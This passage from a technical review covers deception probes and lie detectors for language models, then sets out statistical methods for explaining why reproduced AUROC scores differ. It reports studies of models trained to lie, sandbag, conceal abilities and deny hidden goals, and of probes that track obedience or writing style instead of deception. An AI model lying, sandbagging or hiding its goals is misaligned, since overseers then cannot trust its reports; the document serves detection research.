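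Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and overt lies. On MASK, an instruction to give convenient answers under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, but this choice used the test labels. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets.

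A fairer test used artificial datasets in which the kind of deception was known in advance. The probe matched to that kind beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 datasets. This supports using matched probes to look for one specific kind of deception, such as a model concealing its abilities, but the result is less useful to someone who doesn't know what kind to expect.

One example from MASK suggests that the default probe may be reacting to replies that go against the assigned role. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation, and it truthfully admits a safety problem. The default probe scores this admission as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies scores it as honest.

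von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this idea on Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model factual questions under a neutral prompt, which produced true answers, and under prompts for personas such as a flat-earther, which produced false ones. In this version, the prompt alone gives away the label. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that the probe had to judge the answer.

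In a further test, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "[11]" and "(13)". The results for four of the probes were:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
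| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The paper's own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many probes track obedience. The last column strongly supports this, since Apollo's probe ranks the disobedient true answer as the more deceptive one 83% of the time. But obedience can't fully explain the failures with a shared persona prompt. The DolusChat probe does even worse when the false answer obeys, yet it scores 0.901 with the shared persona prompt, where the true answers also go against the instruction. In its training data, the true and false replies follow the same prompt, so it had no chance to learn the prompt as a shortcut.

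The paper's own probe was trained on simple facts, including cases in which the prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its developers designed the training data to remove that cue. Its 0.976 on personas is more encouraging, because the training data included no personas.

### Deciding which replies are lies

All these AUROCs depend on correct labels. A lie is commonly defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so labelling one requires knowing what a model believes, and nobody has a reference list of a model's beliefs.

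In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, and treated contradictory answers as possible lies. They then had GPT-5 review the cases with the full background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message, 46% changed.

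Using the revised labels, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a reply was a lie. Although these detectors are whole language models, they transferred no better than linear probes. Their AUROC was 0.95 on types of lie that appeared in training and between 0.70 and 0.75 on others. Training on sycophancy helped with other forms of sycophancy, and training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with sandbagging at chess. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

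Random label errors can't explain this gap. If a random quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.75, according to the formula used for the question-answering labels. The same limit would apply to familiar types of lie, but the detectors reached 0.95 on those. Systematic errors could explain the gap. If many "sycophantic lies" are really cases in which an unsure model went along with the user, a detector can learn to spot agreement, which would fit the sycophancy labels but fail everywhere else.

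Hopkins and colleagues suggest this explanation and two more. First, a model may have no internal record of why it gave an answer. In one setting, it picks the option marked with a star and then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star, possibly without representing that the star mattered. Second, playing a role may temporarily change what a model represents as true. A model acting as a company's spokesperson may contradict its neutral answer without representing the contradiction as a lie. In that case, the "deceptive" label is wrong, and the detector learns to identify a change of context.

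Larger models did much better without any training. When the researchers asked Qwen3-235B whether a reply was a lie, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. This is the most hopeful result in the study, but the labels may have inflated the scores. GPT-5 assigned the labels using written definitions that also appeared in some of the detectors' prompts. A prompted detector can make the same errors as a judge, as happened on TRIVIA+. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 6 to 10 of every 10 cases checked, depending on the type of lie.

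### Models with verified beliefs

Another approach is to train a model to lie and verify that it still knows the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive. For most of them, it found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Llama-3.3-70B, the model in many of the studies above, also described itself unreliably. Even without training to deceive, it reported hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of the questions.

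The institute's researchers then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their replies. One of them, for example, works out the user's gender, uses it when relevant and denies knowing it when asked. Further tasks checked whether the models acted on the belief when nobody asked about it. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of negatives that the detector leaves unflagged:

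| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained liars |
|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| Probe on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | 0.82 |

When a prompt told models to lie, the medians were between 0.81 and 0.85. The model that reads the reasoning has an advantage here, because the researchers kept only liars whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so 0.52 doesn't prove that Apollo's probe ranks these replies at random. For example, the layer-40 probe described earlier has an AUROC of 0.94 on denials of knowledge but a balanced accuracy of at most 0.5.

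The institute's researchers point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Any benchmark built this way therefore leaves out lies its builders can't detect, and may make detectors look better than they would be against a model that hides its beliefs well.

Even if we knew exactly what a model believes, "lie" and "deception" would be different labels, because a model can mislead someone using only true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports experiments on three open models in which probes trained on true and false statements detected lies significantly better than they detected this kind of deception. A probe for false statements may therefore score poorly on a deception benchmark even when it works as designed.

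### A detector that recognised the writer

Benchmarks sometimes collect honest and deceptive text from different models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied a sandbagging detector that reads embeddings of the text instead of the activations of the model that wrote it. The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging in a test that mixed several models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

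The detector had learned to recognise each model's style. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving it honest answers from two different models, which it also separated with high accuracy even though no deception was present. They found a similar problem in a second method, which asks a trusted model how suspicious an answer looks. Its suspicion scores mostly tracked whether the answer was wrong (the correlation between suspicion and correctness was −0.66), which is a problem because honest models also make mistakes.

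Some signal remained after the controls. A method that compares a model's answers across contexts caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate. That is well below 89%, but Lin and colleagues designed the method with the confound in mind, so its result is more informative about sandbagging.

### Training on more styles and more lies

If probes fail because their training data are too narrow, broader data should help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested this for writing style on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their AUROCs fell sharply when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, the probes had average AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles that weren't in their training data.

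This large improvement shows that some failures can be fixed without a new kind of detector. But a new style is an easier test than a new kind of deception. Kumar found that probes also transferred poorly between domains, and that reading the wrong layer didn't explain it. The direction that separates honest from deceptive text seems to differ between domains.

The evidence on mixing different kinds of lies in the training data is less consistent. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues raised the average AUROC on a left-out dataset from 0.732 to 0.850 by training on all the other datasets instead of one. Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from combining datasets.

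The largest attempt so far, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), supports mixing. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts covering 28 families of falsehoods and trained probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. They report that these probes work very well on models with hidden goals, where the UK institute's researchers had found probes ineffective.

In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. With the reasoning removed, the best probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A text-only detector can't separate them because the words are the same.

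The test still compares two different models, so part of the score could reflect a difference between them unrelated to lying. This is less likely than in the sandbagging study because the probe hadn't trained on denials from either model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.997 for distinguishing transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals. Model identity alone wouldn't explain that result. Their probes are more complex than Apollo's and had more training data, so we can't tell from the comparison with earlier results how much of the gain comes from the variety of lies.

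## How to find out why a reproduced score differs

When a reproduced score differs from the published one, several things have usually changed at once, and you can't tell from the two scores alone which change mattered. The quickest way to find out is to start with checks that need only arithmetic and leave new experiments for last. This means estimating how far chance could move the score, then recomputing the published figure from released scores, rerunning the original code on the original data, and looking for coding errors. If the gap remains, the next step is to change one thing at a time.

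### How far chance can move an AUROC

Another test set drawn from the same source would give a slightly different AUROC. In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the size of this variation. For an AUROC of A measured on P positives and N negatives, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P · N)},

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random positives both outscore one negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives.

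For an AUROC of 0.94 measured on 41 positives and 17 negatives, Q₁ is 0.887 and Q₂ is 0.911, so the three terms in the square brackets are 0.056, 0.128 and 0.437. Their sum is 0.621. Dividing that by the 697 pairs gives 0.00089, and the square root is 0.030, so a 95% interval is about 0.94 ± 0.06.

These are roughly the numbers of deceptive and honest dialogues in a single test split from the August 2026 experiment on deception probes. The AUROC there ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across random seeds, which is about the spread the formula predicts. Five-fold cross-validation on all 287 dialogues reduced the standard error to about 0.014 and gave an AUROC of 0.9365, just under the minimum of 0.94 that the researcher had set in advance. That shortfall is a quarter of a standard error, so it isn't evidence that the probe was worse than required.

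The formula assumes that test items are independent, and it ignores the variation from retraining a detector. Related items can make the true uncertainty much larger. For the 700 segments from ten participants, Baygin and colleagues got a 95% interval for accuracy of 0.829 to 0.881 when they treated the segments as independent, but 0.677 to 0.916 when they resampled whole participants. RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt, one from each model, so anyone who pools the responses from all six models should resample whole prompts.

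### Comparing two detectors on the same items

If two AUROCs come from separate test sets, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If each standard error is 0.03, the standard error of the difference is 0.042, so a gap smaller than about 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

When both detectors scored the same items, a paired test can detect smaller gaps than an unpaired one, because an unusually hard item tends to lower both AUROCs. DeLong's paired test computes the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. It does this for both detectors and subtracts one detector's shares from the other's, item by item. The squared standard error of the gap is the variance of these differences among positives divided by the number of positives, plus their variance among negatives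 divided by the number of negatives.

If the errors in the two AUROCs above had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap would be 0.013 instead of 0.042, and a gap of 0.03 would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test requires both detectors' scores for every item, and papers often don't release those scores. For other metrics, Baygin and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for yes-or-no decisions and bootstrap resampling for F1 and average precision.

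### When the published score is the best of many

A standard error describes the uncertainty of one result, but a published figure may be the best of several. Suppose a team tries a probe on 32 layers, all equally good, and reports the highest test AUROC. If each layer's score had an independent standard error of 0.03, the highest would be about 0.06 above the true value on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces the effect. If the layers' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the average overestimate would be about 0.03.

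If a layer was chosen for its score on the test set, a second team will probably get a lower score with it on new data, even if they do everything correctly. Rerunning the code on the original test set won't reveal the problem, because the same layer will score highest again. Choosing the layer on separate validation data and using the test set only once avoids this.

Readers can't always tell whether a team did this. Dubanowska and colleagues, for example, report results for their linear probes at the best-performing layer, which is between 14 and 18 depending on the model, and for their random forests at layers between 5 and 24. They don't say which data they used to choose these layers.

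### Recomputing, rerunning and checking the code

Recomputing the published figure from released scores takes minutes and tests the metric and the labels. If a paper has released no scores, an error may still show in its reported figures. Accuracy, for example, must lie between the true-positive rate and the share of negatives correctly left unflagged. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, those rates are 0.84 on 50 positives and 0.94 on 150 negatives. The classifier is right on 42 + 141 of 200 items, so its accuracy must be 0.915, and a reported 0.9133 can't come from the same decisions. This check gives a false alarm if the paper averaged its figures over cross-validation folds. It also requires figures reported to enough decimal places. In another of their examples, nine sets of counts fit the figures at two decimal places, but only one fits at four.

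If the recomputed figure matches, the next step is to rerun the original code on the original data, a test that ReDeEP passed. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the original score, the causes to check are random seeds, software versions, hardware and missing trained weights.

You can often recognise a coding error by its effect on the metrics. If the published and reproduced AUROCs add up to about 1, one team has probably reversed either the scores or the labels. Reversing both is easy to miss because AUROC stays the same, but other metrics change. For the eight statements in the first example, average precision rises from 0.76 to 0.90 while AUROC stays at 0.83.

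Duplicates that appear in both training and test data can inflate a score. Duplicates within the test set can make a score look more precise than it is. For example, including every test item ten times leaves the AUROC unchanged but shrinks its calculated standard error by about two-thirds.

Another common error is to compute an AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Under the normal model used earlier, this lowers an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.84 at the midpoint threshold. Software defaults can also change a score. In one test by Baygin and colleagues, the same predictions got a macro F1 of 0.667 or 0.444, depending on whether the software counted a class that was absent from the data.

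### Changing one thing at a time

If a gap remains after these checks, the possible causes are the model, the data, the label rule, the unit, the metric and the threshold. The metric and the threshold are the easiest to test first, because changing them requires only the saved scores. Changing the label rule requires the texts but no new detector runs, and the same is often true of changing the unit. Changing the data or the model requires running the detector again.

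The separate effects need not add up to the whole gap. The earlier results for ReDeEP on Llama-3 8B, with each dataset's settings tried on both datasets, show why:

| AUROC | RAGTruth settings | Dolly settings |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth data | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly data | 0.501 | 0.622 |

Suppose one team reports an AUROC of 0.754 on RAGTruth and another reports 0.622 on Dolly, each using the settings matched to its dataset. The gap is 0.132. Changing the data first lowers the AUROC by 0.254, and then changing the settings raises it by 0.122. Changing the settings first lowers it by 0.031, and then changing the data lowers it by another 0.101. The effect of the settings changes sign with the order because the best settings depend on the data. Adding the two separate effects, each measured from 0.754, gives a drop of 0.285, more than twice the real one.

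*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) proposes averaging each factor's effect over all possible orders of changing the factors, a method from game theory that yields Shapley values. Here the data would account for a drop of 0.177 and the settings for a gain of 0.045, which add up to the gap. The average treats both factors equally, but it doesn't show how the effect of the settings depends on the data. With six factors, it also requires testing 64 combinations.

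Some of those combinations may not correspond to anything real. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) warns that such averages can give high importance to a hypothetical change that conflicts with the causal relationships among the variables. For example, replacing ROUGE labels with a judge's labels also changes the prevalence, so an effect of "new labels at the old prevalence" may not apply to any benchmark. With only two or three factors, publishing the full table is clearer.

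### SAPLMA's conflicting scores on RAGTruth

SAPLMA, the probe that reads one layer's activations, is a good test of this procedure. Dubanowska and colleagues quote the ReDeEP paper's AUROC of 0.70 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth, and got 0.75 in their own run. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026), the comparison of 22 detection methods, reports 0.46. Its text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but its table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

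The published descriptions differ in at least six ways:

| | Dubanowska and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Model read by the probe | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight |
| Tasks | All three, pooled | "News/QA" |
| Sample | 450 test responses, half of them hallucinated | 500 responses in total, split 153 to 347 |
| Training responses | About 2,500 available | 400 |
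| Classifier | Not specified | Logistic regression on the last token |
| Layer | Best-performing, selection data not stated | Chosen by cross-validation |

The mix of tasks probably explains more than half of the gap between 0.75 and 0.46. In the run by Dubanowska and colleagues, SAPLMA scored only 0.57 on question answering, 0.55 on data-to-text and 0.60 on summaries. The other sample seems to contain little or no data-to-text. If its 153 responses are the hallucinated ones, 31% of the sample is hallucinated, which is close to RAGTruth's overall rate for answers and summaries, whereas an even mix of all three tasks would have about 43%. Without data-to-text, pooling the tasks would raise the score little, so the right figure to compare with 0.46 is about 0.58.

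Whether chance can explain the remaining gap of 0.12 depends on the size of the test set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe testing on a fifth of each dataset, which would be 100 responses here. The standard error of their AUROC would then be about 0.06, so chance could explain the gap. But their published intervals are too narrow for a test set that small. For DRIFT on HaluBench, they give 0.889 to 0.938, or ±0.025, while the Hanley–McNeil formula gives ±0.026 for 500 items and ±0.058 for 100. If they also scored all 500 RAGTruth responses, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors and probably has another cause.

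The amount of training data is a plausible cause of the difference. Each layer of the 70B model has 8,192 activations, so a probe with 400 training examples can fit them perfectly and learn little that carries over to new responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that results on RAGTruth varied widely even with all 400 examples. Another possible cause is that the probe was applied to text written by a different model. RAGTruth's original human labels are for responses from six older models, so either the 70B model processed those responses or its own responses got new labels that the paper doesn't describe.

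Someone could test several of these causes, starting by running the released *PARALLAX* code on Llama-2 7B's responses with all three tasks and the full training set. If the result is close to 0.75, the code isn't the problem. They could then, in successive runs, cut the training set to 400, remove data-to-text, compress the model and finally replace it. A few more runs with the changes in a different order could show whether their effects depend on one another.

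You can't tell from the papers alone which 500 responses Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, which class has 153 items, who wrote the responses, or how Dubanowska and colleagues chose the layer. *PARALLAX* also reports inconsistent AUROCs for DRIFT on MedHallu, with 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in the table of verification checks. The 0.46 could therefore depend on a setting that the paper doesn't mention.

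The gap between 0.70 and 0.75 is smaller but also unexplained. Both scores are for Llama-2 7B and probably use the same 450 test responses, so sampling error should explain little of the gap. Repeated runs by Dubanowska and colleagues varied by less than 0.01, so random seeds are also an unlikely cause. A difference in layer or implementation is more likely.

### Separating harder data from a worse detector

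Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a prediction model on patients from another hospital. A lower AUROC may mean that the model's rules don't hold for the new patients. It may also come from a difference in case mix, the make-up of the patient group. If the new patients resemble one another more, they are harder to rank even with a correct model.

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) propose comparing the case mix of the original and new samples before interpreting the score. They train a "membership model" to predict which sample a patient comes from, given the patient's characteristics and outcome. An AUROC near 0.5 for this model means the samples are alike, so the new test shows only whether the result is reproducible. If the membership AUROC is higher, the test also shows whether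 the prediction model works on different kinds of patients. They also compare the average and spread of the prediction model's scores in the two samples.

Their example is a model that predicts blood clots in the leg, with an AUROC of 0.79 on the original patients:

| New sample | Membership AUROC | Prediction AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The model did better on the two samples that differed more from the original. The scores were more spread out in both, which makes patients easier to rank.

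In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) compare the observed AUROC with the AUROC expected if the model's predicted probabilities were correct. They calculate the expected AUROC by repeatedly drawing artificial outcomes for the new patients from these probabilities and computing the AUROC on them.

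In one simulation, the true relationship stayed the same but the patients were more alike. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, close to the expected 0.89, so the model was still sound. In another, the relationship was weaker and the patients were more varied. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the expected value was 0.96, so the model was worse even though its score hadn't changed.

In their study of patients with brain injuries, the same comparison shows that two nearly equal results had different causes. A model with an AUROC of 0.71 on its original patients scored 0.68 on one new dataset, where the expected value was 0.69, and 0.69 on another, where the expected value was 0.77. Case mix explains the first result, but in the second the model itself did worse than it should have.

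With some adjustments, these methods could help with detectors. Many detectors' scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so a researcher would first have to convert them using the original benchmark. The membership model also needs a small set of inputs, such as length, task, label and the detector's score, because a classifier given all of a model's activations can almost always tell two text datasets apart, as Fomin's did for prompt attacks. That difference doesn't by itself predict a lower score. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* (2024) found that a brain haemorrhage model still ranked patients well in most of the groups that the paper's membership models could easily distinguish. A researcher also can't use the expected AUROC to tell a worse detector from a new label rule, because both weaken the link between scores and labels.

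Reporting is also incomplete in medicine. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, reviewed 90 publications that appeared to test a model on new patients. Only 55.6% described specifically what kind of transfer they were testing. Alpers and Westphal also ask authors to state whether they are evaluating one fixed model or the method that trains it. For SAPLMA, each team trained its own probe, so the conflicting scores are evidence about the training method under different conditions, not about one fixed detector.

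### What to release with a score

Debray and colleagues note that their comparison is difficult without the original patients' data, and ask authors to publish at least the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores. For a detector, the most useful thing to release is a file with one row per test item. The file can omit the texts if they are private or dangerous.

| Release | What others can do with it |
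|---|---|
| An identifier, task, source, label and score for every test item | Recompute the metric, split it by task, find duplicates and run a paired test |
| The texts, the annotators' spans and the label rule, including any judge's prompt | Relabel the items or score another unit |
| The trained detector, its threshold and the data used to set the threshold | Test the same detector on new data without retraining it |
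| The training data, code, software versions and seeds | Rerun the training and measure how much the result varies |
| Every layer and setting tried, with the data used to choose among them | Estimate how much selection raised the score |
| The mean and standard deviation of the scores in each class | Compare case mix when the item scores must stay private |
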